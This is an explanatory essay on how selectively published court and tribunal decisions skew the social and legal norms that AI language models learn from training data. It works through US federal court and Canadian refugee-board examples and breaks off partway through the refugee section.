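# What AI models learn about social norms from selectively published official records

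## How a partial record misleads a model

Courts, tribunals, regulators and online platforms decide many more cases than they publish. *Selective publication* occurs when a body releases only some of its decisions and does not choose them at random. The *published record* is the decisions that outsiders can obtain, and the *full set of decisions* is everything the body decided in the period, released or not. Lawyers and scholars have long had to rely on the published record alone to judge how officials apply a rule. The same problem now arises on a larger scale with AI models, because developers train them on official documents, which are free and plentiful. The officials who set the publication rules did not have this use in mind. Freilich (2025), in *Law as a Lamppost*, notes that patents are the largest component of C4, a Google dataset used to train many large language models (the systems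 that run chatbots), and that court opinions fill a significant part of The Pile, another such dataset.

The claims that a record is skewed, that a model is skewed, and that the record skewed the model are easy to conflate, but each needs its own evidence. Counting can establish that a record is skewed. Finding out whether a model shares the skew requires testing the model. Showing that the record caused the skew requires a comparison, for instance between two models that differ only in the decisions they learned from.

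### A tribunal with 460 published decisions

A hypothetical tribunal decides 10,000 claims in a year and grants 6,000 of them. Its *base rate* of grants, the share of all decisions with that outcome, is 60%. The tribunal publishes 1% of its grants (60 decisions) and 10% of its refusals (400 decisions). An outsider who reads all 460 published decisions finds a grant rate of 13%, even though every decision is genuine and the count is correct.

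The general rule is easiest to see in odds, the number of grants for each refusal. Write G and R for the numbers of grants and refusals in the full set, and p<sub>G</sub> and p<sub>R</sub> for their *publication rates*, the chance that a decision of each kind enters the published record. Then:

$$\frac{\text{published grants}}{\text{published refusals}} = \frac{G \times p_G}{R \times p_R} = \frac{G}{R} \times \frac{p_G}{p_R}$$

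Published odds equal true odds times the ratio of the two publication rates. Here the true odds are 6,000 to 4,000, or 1.5, and the ratio of publication rates is 0.1. The published odds are therefore 0.15, which corresponds to a share of 0.15/1.15, or 13%.

The distortion depends only on how much more often the tribunal publishes refusals than grants, so a bigger record isn't necessarily more accurate. If the tribunal published ten times as much of everything, outsiders would have 600 grants and all 4,000 refusals, nearly half its output, and would still see a grant rate of 13%. If it published 2% of grants next year instead of 1%, the published grant rate would jump to 23% even though the tribunal still granted 60% of claims. A reader also can't work out the true grant rate from the record alone. A published rate of 13% could come from a tribunal that grants 13% of claims and publishes grants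 and refusals at the same rate, or from one that grants 90% and publishes refusals at sixty times the rate of grants.

Statisticians use the same algebra when they deliberately sample by outcome. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) deals with events such as wars and vetoes, where non-events outnumber events by dozens or thousands to one. A researcher may collect every war and only a fraction of the peaceful cases, then correct for that fraction because it is known. Someone who downloads a tribunal's decisions usually doesn't know what fraction of each kind of case was published.

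### Where cases drop out

Information is also lost before publication. The legal scholar Kritzer describes problems as passing through a series of stages, with barriers between them, before they become lawsuits, and most never get past the early barriers. Miller and Sarat (1980), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured this with a telephone survey of about 1,000 households in each of five US federal court districts. Interviewers asked whether households had experienced any of 33 kinds of problem in the previous three years, mostly problems worth $1,000 or more, and what they had done about them. Miller and Sarat counted a problem as a dispute if the other side resisted the household's claim.

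| Per 1,000 grievances | All kinds | Accidents and injuries | Discrimination | After divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

A post-divorce grievance was 56 times as likely to reach court as a discrimination grievance. Part of that gap exists because changing alimony often requires a court order, unlike resolving a complaint about a faulty appliance. Households also decided for themselves what counted as a grievance, so nobody knows how many of the discrimination complaints a court would have upheld, and the survey is old. Still, someone reading the court files from those districts would have badly misjudged which problems people had.

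*Ideology, Scholarship, and Sociolegal Change*, which revisits a debate over whether Americans sue too much, recounts the finding that only a small proportion of lawsuits went to trial. Both sides have good reason to settle when they can foresee the result, which leaves judges with a larger share of doubtful cases. Court decisions omit settled disputes and unreported breaches. Even if a court published everything it wrote, outsiders would still not know how often people break a rule or what usually happens when they do.

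Some decisions come without reasons. A US judge who tries a case alone often writes an opinion with findings of fact. A jury says who won. According to figures for state courts in 2005 that Freilich cites, juries heard 98.7% of medical malpractice trials and 92.1% of motor vehicle trials, but only 3.5% of mortgage foreclosure trials. Judges do write opinions on motions in jury cases, so malpractice is not a blank. But a model would find much more reasoning about the facts of foreclosures. (Freilich later predicts the reverse, an AI judge that is good at malpractice and poor at foreclosure, which her own figures contradict.)

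Other reasons are written down but not published. Terms.law's *How AI Risks Widening the Justice Gap* (2023), a blog post and so a rough guide at best, claims that a new British government site for "significant" cases omits a quarter of recent judgments.

Databases may also omit records that courts release. Freilich reports that Google Scholar indexes every federal district court but not the lower courts of every state. Federal judges hear disputes under state law, but mainly those between citizens of different states with more than $75,000 at stake. If a model learned state law from federal opinions, its training data would therefore include few disputes between neighbours. Judicature, a US journal about the courts, uses the term "selection bias" for this kind of mismatch between training data and the cases a system handles in use.

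The last loss happens before training, when developers often strip out text that looks offensive or private. *Pile of Law* (2022), which introduced a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text, warns that a toxicity filter can have unexpected effects on who and what a dataset represents. For example, a filter that deleted every page containing a racial slur would disproportionately remove discrimination rulings. *Pile of Law* left its content unfiltered, partly so that others could use it to find the faults in such filters.

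These losses multiply. Suppose grants are half as likely as refusals to survive each of three steps (written reasons, release, collection). Grants then reach the training data at one-eighth the rate of refusals, and the tribunal's 60% grant rate appears as 16% in that data.

### Base rates, boundaries and penalties

A model's errors depend on whether it is learning the stated norm or the applied norm. The *stated norm* is the rule as written in a law, a policy or a set of reasons. The *applied norm* is the pattern of outcomes when the body handles real cases. For example, two tribunals may have the same rule allowing them to accept a late claim "for good reason", but one accepts nineteen late claims in twenty and the other accepts one in twenty. A model that has learned only the stated norm can quote the rule correctly and still give a late claimant very poor advice.

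A skewed record does not necessarily distort every part of the applied norm that a model may infer. These parts are the base rate, the boundary (which facts separate a grant from a refusal) and, where the body imposes sanctions, the usual penalty. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, suppose that 6,000 of the claimants have a supporting document and 4,000 do not. Publication still depends only on the outcome, at rates of 1% and 10%.

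| | All grants | All refusals | True grant rate | Published grants | Published refusals | Published grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With document | 5,400 | 600 | 90% | 54 | 60 | 47% |
| Without document | 600 | 3,400 | 15% | 6 | 340 | 2% |

A document multiplies the odds of a grant by 51 in both the full set and the published record, because the publication ratio shifts both rows by the same factor and cancels out. A model trained on the 460 published decisions could therefore learn exactly how much a document matters but greatly underestimate how often people win. It would predict refusal for a documented claim, because only 47% of those claims succeed in the published record, although the tribunal grants nine in ten.

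A published record can also show the correct grant rate but mislead a model about why claims succeed. If the tribunal publishes 5% of grants and 5% of refusals, but picks the grants only from claims with a document, the published grant rate is 60%, which matches the true rate. However, the record omits all 600 people who won without a document, so a document looks like a requirement.

A partial record can mislead a model about the size of a typical penalty even if it correctly shows what counts as a breach. Suppose a regulator fines 900 firms $1,000 each and 100 firms $50,000 each, then publishes every large fine and a tenth of the small ones. The median fine is $1,000, but the median published fine is $50,000, because the record contains 100 large fines and only 90 small ones.

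The boundaries a model learns have another weakness that full publication would not fix. Judges write their decisions after seeing the facts, and they write to justify the result. *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference* (2024) points out that even a section headed "Case Facts" could be arranged to favour the writer's preferred outcome. Researchers commonly delete passages that reveal the result before training a model to predict it, but they cannot delete the slant in how the facts are presented. Cases may therefore be easier to tell apart in the written decisions than they were at the hearing.

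### A thin record and an empty one

The tribunal published only 60 grants, but a model can still learn something from them about what a successful claim looks like, and an analyst who knows the publication rates can weight them to reflect the true number. A *missing category* is a kind of outcome whose publication rate is zero or close to it. If the rate is zero, the odds formula gives published odds of zero whatever the true odds were, and the analyst has no examples to weight up to 6,000.

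An empty category can be read as a rare one when the records are a proper sample. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a study of French court decisions, researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to find passages that apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. To check whether o3 had rejected genuine examples, they had legal experts read a control sample of 100 rejected candidates. The experts confirmed none as genuine. If 3% of the rejected candidates had been genuine, a sample of 100 would contain none only about one time in twenty, so the researchers could put the share of genuine examples among them below roughly 3%. They called this a bound on the bias, not proof of its absence.

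The same arithmetic gives a grant rate below 1% for a tribunal whose 460 published decisions contain no grants. If the tribunal never writes up grants, the true rate could be 60%, or anything else, and another thousand published refusals would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

A model trained on a record with few examples of an outcome underestimates how likely that outcome is. If the record omits the outcome entirely, a classifier that chooses among the labels in its training data cannot predict it. A general-purpose language model can do better because it has probably read statutes and news reports that mention the outcome. Even so, it may know from the stated norm that people can win without having any example of someone winning.

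### From frequencies in text to expectations

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word. At each point in the training text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training penalises it more the less probability it gave the word that actually came next. Suppose the text contains 460 decisions that all use the same phrase before giving the outcome, which is "refused" in 400 and "granted" in 60, and nothing earlier in the text helps to predict which. If the model gives "refused" a probability of q and "granted" a probability of 1 − q, its total penalty is −400 log q − 60 log(1 − q). This is smallest when q is 400/460, or about 87%, so training pushes the model towards the skewed proportion in the text.

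In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this first stage, called pretraining, as fitting the distribution of text, and argue that it leaves a model's probabilities well calibrated to that text. Wagner and Abend (2025) explain in *Express Your Doubts* that the probabilities would also match events in the world only if the training data consisted solely of faithful reports, in the proportions in which the events occur. A selectively published record does not meet that condition, even if every report in it is faithful.

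A model's answer also depends on how the question is put. A model that continues a decision in the tribunal's style should write "refused" about 87% of the time. If it is asked to predict the result of a claim, it is most accurate when it always names the likelier outcome, as Wagner and Abend explain, so it would answer "refused" 100% of the time. If it is asked what share of claims succeed, it might use the 60% figure from an annual report. Wagner and Abend favour asking for the share directly, though they concede that the probabilities models state in words are often poorly calibrated. Later training, which rewards helpful answers rather than faithful imitation of text, can change all of these numbers.

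Some direct evidence indicates that models rely on frequency when they should be weighing the case in front of them. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes tests in which models judged whether one statement follows from another. The models erred more often when the usual frequency pattern was weak or pointed to the wrong answer, and those with extra training on such tasks relied on the pattern more. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of how an association common in the training text can override evidence in the prompt. Neither paper concerns official decisions, so they make this explanation plausible for tribunals but do not test it there.

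Text from unofficial sources can be lopsided too. *Reporting bias* is the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Won the race" was more than six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, in a year when the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes. People leave out what their readers would assume, and they write about what interests them. Gordon and Van Durme also repeat a story that Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, once yielded the conclusion that everyone born before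 1900 was famous, because the only people from that era in the database were famous ones.

Reporting bias comes from the habits of millions of writers, while selective publication comes from the rules and workloads of one institution. The two can compound, because journalists who cover a tribunal write about its published decisions and prefer the striking ones. More text of the same kind does not supply what is missing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found this for models that learn from captioned images.

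Official records can also contain remarks about what usually happens, which a count of outcomes misses. One of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a refusal that opens with "although the tribunal ordinarily accepts such evidence" adds one to the count of refusals but also describes the tribunal's usual practice. A capable model could learn from such remarks, and its picture of the tribunal might then be more accurate than the raw proportions suggest. This is one reason to test models directly instead of inferring their errors from the record.

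### The case for a chosen record

Bodies that publish selectively often say, with some justification, that they publish the decisions that matter. Most of what a tribunal does is routine. If one claim in a hundred raises a genuine question about what the rule means, a random sample of 460 decisions would contain four or five of them, and the rest would apply settled points in a few lines. An editor who chose for significance could fill all 460 places with decisions that explain the rule. For a model that has to learn the stated norm, the editor's collection is probably better training material, and law students learn from casebooks for much the same reason. Kamath and colleagues found something similar with image captions. More ordinary captions did not teach models to count or to handle negation, but annotations that people wrote to special instructions did help.

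The argument does not hold for the applied norm. Decisions that clarify a rule tend to come from cases where the rule is in doubt, so a model that learned only from them would take the rule to be more contested than it is for the other 99 in 100 claimants. The editor's collection may help a chatbot explain what counts as a good reason for lateness, but a user deciding whether a late claim is worth the fee needs to know what happens to late claims in general.

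A selective record is also easier to defend if someone chose the cases for clarity and included cases decided each way. A court that releases the rulings its judges consider instructive can partly defend its selection on these grounds. A tribunal whose staff write reasons only for refusals is selecting by who might appeal rather than for clarity, since a successful claimant has no reason to appeal.

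## US federal courts: the opinions that are published and those that are not

Since the 1980s, legal scholars have compared the opinions of US federal courts with the courts' own case counts. District courts hold trials, twelve regional courts of appeals (called circuits) review the results, and the Supreme Court reviews a small number of appeals. Cases drop out of the record at each of these three levels, for different reasons.

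### What "unpublished" means

An appeals court opinion is "published" if the panel that hears the appeal marks it for the Federal Reporter, a series of law reports printed by West. A published opinion binds the trial courts below and later panels of the same court. An "unpublished" opinion settles the case for the parties but binds nobody else. Before the Second World War, almost all final decisions in ordinary appeals went into the Federal Reporter. As McAlister (2021) recounts in *Missing Decisions*, that changed in the 1970s and 1980s, when caseloads grew and judges wanted to spend less time explaining easy cases. By 1985 the appeals courts were publishing 41% of their decisions on the merits, and by 2017 about 12%.

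Many unpublished opinions are easy to find. West began printing them in 2001, and the subscription databases Westlaw and Lexis carry them. Lawyers in every circuit may cite those issued since 2007. An "unpublished" opinion on Westlaw is part of the published record in the wider sense, because outsiders can obtain it.

Whether outsiders can find a ruling often depends on what the court calls it. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal courts to post their "written opinions" online. The First Circuit posts the rulings it calls "opinions" but leaves those it calls "judgments" in PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, which charges ten cents a page and has no keyword search. Some of these judgments contain several pages of reasoning. Commercial databases collect mainly from free court pages and don't routinely pay PACER's fees, so most of these judgments never reach them.

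Other cases end with no reasoning to collect. About a third of appeals end on procedural grounds, and in 2018 court clerks handled three-quarters of those, mostly because the appellant had withdrawn or defaulted. Judges also sometimes decide the merits without comment. The Eighth Circuit did so in 57.5% of its merits decisions in 2017, while the Second, Fourth and Tenth Circuits almost never did. In the district courts, a case that settles may leave only a line on the docket, the court's list of events in the case.

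### Job-discrimination cases and other trial-court rulings

In the classic audit of trial courts, *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, Siegelman and Donohue (1990) searched Lexis for the docket numbers of all 4,310 job-discrimination cases filed in Chicago's federal district court between July 1972 and December 1986. Although they generously counted any opinion on Lexis as published, only 867 cases (20%) had one. In samples from seven urban districts, the average was 14%, with 30% in New York and less than 6% in Dallas, Atlanta and New Orleans. Overall, they say, 80 to 90% of filings leave no published opinion.

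They then drew random samples of Chicago cases with and without opinions and read the original court files. The outcomes differed considerably.

| How the case ended | With an opinion (112 cases) | Without an opinion (103 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 35% | 68% |
| Plaintiff won at trial | 8% | 1% |
| Defendant won, or plaintiff dropped the case | 54% | 28% |
| Other | 3% | 3% |

Excluding settlements and the "other" cases, plaintiffs won 13% of the cases with an opinion and 3% of those without. Weighting the two groups by their shares of all filings (20% and 80%) gives an overall win rate of about 7%, roughly half of what a reader of Lexis would find. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single plaintiff's win among the cases without opinions, and a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

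The shortage of settlements among cases with an opinion is much clearer. With the same weights, about 61% of all the cases settled, compared with 35% of those with an opinion. Some of these "settlements" may have been cases that the plaintiff dropped, but many plaintiffs who settle receive something. Someone who learned about job-discrimination suits from opinions would therefore overestimate a worker's chance of winning in court and probably underestimate the chance of getting any money.

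Cases with opinions also differed from those without in the sums plaintiffs received and the kinds of case involved. Successful plaintiffs received an average of $47,907 each in cases with opinions and $12,375 in cases without, although these averages come from only 15 and 18 cases respectively. Class actions made up 13% of the cases with opinions and 2% of those without. Age discrimination featured in 25% of the cases with opinions and 7% of those without, and race discrimination in 48% and 64%.

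Scholars had already drawn wrong conclusions from records like this. The sociologist Paul Burstein studied appeals court decisions and concluded that women often act collectively against discrimination and win more than half their cases. Siegelman and Donohue checked this against a national sample of 1,106 job-discrimination suits, most of which never reached an appeals court. Of the 356 that alleged sex discrimination, only 16% had more than one plaintiff. Overall, plaintiffs won closer to 20% of job-discrimination cases. Burstein described the appealed cases correctly but generalised from them too freely, and a language model trained on the same opinions could easily make the same mistake.

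The opinions also overrepresent New York. The New York district accounted for 22% of the closed civil cases in the seven districts but 39% of the opinions. A model trained on those opinions would learn more about how New York judges apply federal law than about how judges in Atlanta or New Orleans apply it.

District judges choose which of their opinions to send to the Federal Supplement, the printed series for trial courts, and the evidence is mixed on whether the cases they leave out are less important. *Decision Making* reports that many scholars take the published opinions to represent those courts' major policy decisions. However, Siegelman and Donohue cite a small study of the federal court in Minnesota, in which Susan Olson asked lawyers whether their cases had raised broader legal issues and found no relationship between their answers and whether the court had published an opinion.

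The skew also affects rulings made early in a case. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a suit on the ground that, even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true, the law provides no remedy. *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions* (Reinert, 2019) examined rulings on these motions and found that Westlaw and Lexis over-represent certain types of decisions, districts and cases. Earlier work by Marc Franklin, which Siegelman and Donohue cite, found that trial judges were more likely to publish when they ended a case, for instance by granting a motion to dismiss, than when they let it continue. If that still holds, the available opinions make early dismissal look more common than it is.

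Using a larger database reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020), in *Mapping the Iceberg*, compared the district courts' work as it appears in published opinions, in Westlaw or Lexis, and in PACER's fuller records, and found that it looked different in each. They consider published opinions particularly unsuitable for studying trial courts because litigation there has many stages. A judge may rule on several motions in a case that eventually settles, and an opinion on one of them doesn't show how the case ended.

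### Appeals that the databases missed

Until recently, most scholars assumed that Westlaw and Lexis held nearly every reasoned decision of the appeals courts, published or not. Staff at both companies told McAlister much the same. McAlister tested this by comparing the number of merits decisions each circuit reported with the number of database entries for the same dates. In the year to September 2017, the twelve circuits reported 34,045 merits decisions. Lexis had 24,826 entries, Bloomberg Law 24,716 and Westlaw 24,446, so at least 27% of the decisions were missing from each. The true gap was larger, because the entries included duplicates and procedural orders.

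A year later Lexis had 33,528 entries for 31,408 reported decisions, but coverage was uneven across regions. Most of the surplus came from the Ninth Circuit on the west coast, for which Lexis held 11,546 entries against 7,386 merits decisions. For the First Circuit it still had only 334 entries against 760 merits decisions.

To find out what was missing, McAlister and a research assistant retrieved a year of First Circuit judgments from PACER. They found 625 ordinary appeals decided on the merits, of which 253, or 40%, were in none of the three commercial databases. The court had upheld the decision below in 90% of the missing cases. In the remaining 25, it had set the decision aside or sent the case back, but it had not reversed any outright. To tell how far the databases misstate an appellant's chances, we would also need to know how often the court ruled for appellants in the other 372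 cases.

The skew by type of litigant is clearer. People without lawyers brought 49% of the missing appeals, compared with 32% of all appeals that the First Circuit closed that year. Criminal appeals were 67% of the missing group and 32% of the court's merits decisions. The median length of the missing rulings was 140 words, though thirty had more than 500. A fifth of the missing rulings cited no case law.

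One of the longer ones was *Jones v. Gelb*. Antonio Jones, a prisoner, said that an officer had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in full restraints, shortly after knee surgery. The First Circuit ruled that a jury could find the officer had acted maliciously, and revived that part of the lawsuit. According to official statistics, which count a partial win as a loss, the court reversed or sent back no other state prisoner's appeal that year. The databases' First Circuit decisions for 2017 might therefore give a model no example of a state prisoner winning, because of the label on a document and not because of any policy of concealing such wins.

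Immigrants were affected as well as prisoners. McAlister cites an earlier study by Michael Kagan, Rebecca Gill and Fatma Marouf, who found that Westlaw lacked almost all of the substantive immigration rulings they were looking for and Lexis lacked many.

The choice of which opinions to publish creates a much larger imbalance between litigants. *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2022) found that from 2008 to 2018, appellants without a lawyer were twelve times less likely to receive a published opinion than those with one. Prisoners and immigrants also had low publication rates, while cases that the US government originally brought had high ones. According to McAlister, about half of all federal appellants have no lawyer. Together, these figures imply that only about 8% of published opinions come from their appeals. These appeals often fail (circuits reversed fewer than 5% of state prisoners' appeals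 in 2017), so publishing few of the opinions probably makes appeals in general look more successful than they are.

The judges' characteristics are related to what gets published. Researchers often estimate the effect of a judge's politics by comparing how panels with different party affiliations decide published cases, which works only if the published cases from each kind of panel are comparable. *The Problem of Data Bias* (Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, 2020) used computational text analysis on more than 150,000 published appeals court opinions from 1970 to 2010 and found that the cases' characteristics varied with the judges' party affiliations.

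That could create an apparent political difference where none exists. Suppose two panels each hear 100 similar appeals, grant 10 and reject 90. The first publishes all 10 grants and 10 rejections, and the second publishes 2 grants and 18 rejections. The published grant rates are 50% and 10%, although the panels decided alike. Carlson and colleagues measured differences in the cases but did not calculate a true grant rate for each party. Their result is a reason for caution about studies of judges' politics, but it doesn't establish that politics has no effect.

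Varsava (2024) found that, with other factors held constant, courts were more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and by white judges than by Black judges. Opinions by women and Black judges also received fewer citations, but that gap disappeared when Varsava controlled for publication. A judge's apparent influence on the law may therefore partly reflect which of that judge's opinions the court chose to make binding.

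### Why clear cases rarely reach a judge

Settlement leaves judges with a larger share of doubtful cases. George Priest and Benjamin Klein's influential 1984 explanation starts from the fact that a trial costs both sides money.

Let v be the sum at stake, p<sub>P</sub> the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and p<sub>D</sub> the defendant's estimate of the same chance. Let c<sub>P</sub> and c<sub>D</sub> be their costs of going to trial. The plaintiff will accept any offer above p<sub>P</sub>v − c<sub>P</sub>, and the defendant will pay anything up to p<sub>D</sub>v + c<sub>D</sub>. They have no deal to make only if the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum:

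$$(p_P - p_D)\,v > c_P + c_D$$

If a $100,000 claim would cost each side $10,000 to try, the two sides will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's. When the evidence is overwhelming, the plaintiff might estimate a 99% chance and the defendant 95%, so they settle. When the evidence is evenly balanced, small differences in how they read it might produce estimates of 65% and 40%, so they go to trial. The cases left for judges therefore tend to be ones that either side could win.

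In the basic model, both sides are equally well informed, their errors are unbiased and they have the same amount at stake. As their estimates become more accurate, the tried cases move closer to the boundary and the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%. This happens whether plaintiffs deserve to win 20% of all disputes or 80%. It also happens if the law changes. If a new statute made discrimination easier to prove, for example, the parties would settle the cases that had become clear and go to trial over a new set of doubtful ones.

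Actual win rates often differ from 50%. As noted above, plaintiffs in job-discrimination cases won only about 20% of the time. Siegelman and Donohue reconcile this with the theory by dropping the assumption that both sides have equal stakes. An employer who loses may face bad publicity and similar claims from other workers, so it pays more to settle strong claims and leaves weaker ones for trial. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a suitable difference in stakes could explain almost any win rate.

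The direct evidence for the theory is also thin. The theory implies that more uncertain cases are more likely to produce an opinion and to have win rates near 50%. Plaintiffs won 35% of trials in cases with opinions and 25% in cases without, but the second figure comes from only four trials. Settlement rates in the same samples support the theory better, because the simpler cases without opinions settled about twice as often.

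Other researchers have questioned whether settlement distorts the record at all, including Eric Helland, Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee in their 2018 article "Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation". Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, accept that settlement could in principle remove cases at random but think this is unlikely in general.

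### Estimating what settlement removed

The usual statistical correction for this problem, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, requires data on settled cases as well as decided ones. Such data are rare outside a few areas, such as medical malpractice, where insurers keep records. Hylton and Kim set out to correct estimates using appellate opinions alone. They solve the settlement condition for the sum at stake, so that a case reaches an appellate decision only if

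$$v > \bar{v} = \frac{c_P + c_D}{p_P - p_D}$$

Here the costs and estimates are those for the appeal. The threshold v̄ can't be observed directly, so they model it together with the size of the award. They use the number of lawyers and the length of the appellate opinion as proxies for the costs. Their proxies for how far the parties disagreed are whether the defendant was allegedly liable for someone else's fault, whether the dead person was allegedly to blame, and who won at trial.

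Ignoring the threshold can hide discrimination. Suppose families of white victims have claims worth $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000, and families of Black victims have claims worth $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000. The average gap is $4,000. If only claims above $5,000 reach the appeals court, all three white families appear in the record but only the Black family with the $6,000 claim does. The average gap in the record is then $2,000.

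Hylton and Kim applied their method to 136 Louisiana appellate decisions on compensation for deaths between 1901 and 1950. In an ordinary regression that controlled for the victim's wage, occupation and family circumstances, white victims' families received an estimated $4,006 more than Black victims' families. The corrected estimate was $6,152, which is 54% higher. When they added the victim's age, the region and the number of plaintiffs, the correction raised the estimated gap from $4,004 to $5,776.

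Hylton and Kim call the exercise largely a "proof of concept", and its results need cautious reading. Only about 21 of the victims were Black. The method assumes that unexplained variation in awards and thresholds follows a joint normal distribution, and that the parties at trial don't think ahead to an appeal. Nobody can check the corrected figure without the settled cases. The correction also deals only with settlement, so it would not fix any bias in the court's choice of which decisions to publish. The exercise is still useful because it suggests how large the error could be. Anyone who took the Louisiana opinions at face value may have missed a third of the racial gap.

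### The Supreme Court

The Supreme Court is the extreme case because it selects nearly all of its own docket. Thousands of losing parties ask it for review each year, and it refuses most of them, usually without giving reasons. Kastellec and Lax warn in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* that selection bias matters even for simple patterns of judicial behaviour, and reversal rates are an example. The Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, while the appeals courts uphold most of those that reach them. The justices have little reason to take a case merely to agree with the court below, unless other courts disagree on the point, so the Court's high reversal rate doesn't mean that appeals court judges are wrong most of the time.

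Always guessing "reverse" would therefore be right more often than not. A prediction system has to beat that rule before anyone can credit it with understanding the Court. The same reversal rate would badly mislead someone deciding whether to ask for review. If 5,000 parties ask, the Court might hear 60 of them and reverse in 36. The reversal rate in its opinions would then be 60%, but fewer than 1% of the parties who asked would have gotten the lower court's decision overturned.

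Cases are also filtered at each stage before they reach the Supreme Court. Kastellec and Lax point out that a dispute gets as far as the justices only if it is not settled before trial, a party decides to appeal, and it is not settled before the appeal is decided. The justices then choose which of the remaining cases to hear. Supreme Court opinions are among the most widely quoted texts in American law, so these cases will appear repeatedly in a language model's training data, in textbooks, news reports and later judgments. The data will contain far less about disputes that ended earlier.

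### What reaches training collections

Westlaw and Lexis charge for access, so builders of open training collections depend mostly on free sources, which can have larger gaps. One such source is the federal government's searchable collection of court opinions, formerly called FDsys and now part of the website govinfo. When McAlister searched it in 2019, it held 17,297 appeals court entries for the year to September 2017, equal to about half of the reported merits decisions. For the following year the figure was 42%, and coverage varied enormously between circuits.

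| Circuit, year to September 2018 | Share of reported merits decisions | Share of entries in the free collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth (California and the west) | 24% | 3% |
| Fourth (Maryland to South Carolina) | 10% | 23% |
| Second (New York, Connecticut, Vermont) | 7% | 0% |
| Tenth (Rocky Mountains and plains) | 4% | 14% |

The entries include some procedural orders, and courts may have added more since 2019. But a developer who downloaded that year's appeals in 2019 would have had more than four times as many from the Tenth Circuit as from the much busier Ninth, and none from the Second. A model trained on them could learn a lopsided picture of federal law even if no judge had favoured one side.

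Pile of Law, the legal text collection from 2022, takes its court opinions from CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. CourtListener gathers opinions from court websites, so it keeps the courts' distinction between "opinions" and "judgments". It also holds filings and docket entries from PACER, some of which are included in Pile of Law. Many of these come from users who paid for a document and shared their copy. Docket entries usefully supplement the opinions because they can show that a case settled or that a judge dismissed it without an opinion. However, users tend to buy documents from cases that interest them, so the shared dockets are not a random sample either.

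Harvard's Caselaw Access Project scanned the bound volumes of court reports in the law school's library. According to its documentation, the collection covers decisions that courts designated for official publication and omits filings, orders and most lower-court decisions. Common Pile, a 2025 collection of openly licensed text for training language models, combines material from Harvard's project and CourtListener. Combining them fills some gaps, but a ruling that a court neither printed nor posted free of charge is likely to be missing from both.

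Developers can use such documentation to see which courts and document types a collection covers. To correct a base rate, they would also need the publication rate for each outcome, such as the share of successful and unsuccessful appeals that each circuit released. The circuits' annual statistics supply some of the totals, but matching them to the documents in a collection requires docket-by-docket work like McAlister's, which covered one circuit in one year.

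## Canadian refugee claims: the grants that were rarely written up

McAlister had to search court dockets one by one to find out what was missing from the US databases. Canada's refugee tribunal, the Immigration and Refugee Board, counts its own grants and refusals, so outsiders can compare its published decisions with those totals. The published first-instance decisions omit nearly all the claimants who won.

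### From claim to court

The Refugee Protection Division of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board normally makes the first decision on a claim after a private hearing. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Singh* that claimants must have an oral hearing if their credibility is in question. The law now requires a hearing before the Division refuses a claim, but not before it grants one. Staff pick out claims that look well founded on paper, such as those from countries where the Board accepts at least 80% of claimants. According to the Board's *Members' Decisions Explanatory Note*, the results in these cases are "overwhelmingly positive".

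A claimant who loses can usually appeal to the Refugee Appeal Division, which opened in December 2012. It reconsiders the whole case, can accept new evidence and doesn't have to defer to the first decision. The losing side can then ask the Federal Court for judicial review. The court must first agree to hear the case, which lawyers call granting leave. It then gives the Board's decision some deference and sends the case back if it finds a serious fault. Some claimants who arrive through the United States can't appeal there and must go straight to the court. They accounted for about 8% of first-instance decisions over five years.

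A refusal can therefore produce three sets of written reasons, while a grant usually ends the case. Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, explains why few grants reached the public. For much of the period from 2006 to 2020, the Board did not usually write reasons when it granted protection. It published only a small fraction of its first-instance decisions, and in 2020 it stopped publishing them. Grants seldom reach court either, because the government rarely challenges them.

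### A 4% grant rate and a 68% grant rate

Rehaag's study includes 6,198 first-instance decisions that the Immigration and Refugee Board published between 2006 and 2020. The Refugee Protection Division finalized 42,458 claims in the 2019–20 financial year alone, according to the Board's *Refugee Protection Division (RPD) statistics*. Rehaag breaks down outcomes only for the 5,080 decisions that also make clear how long the claimant waited before claiming, and 220 of those are grants.

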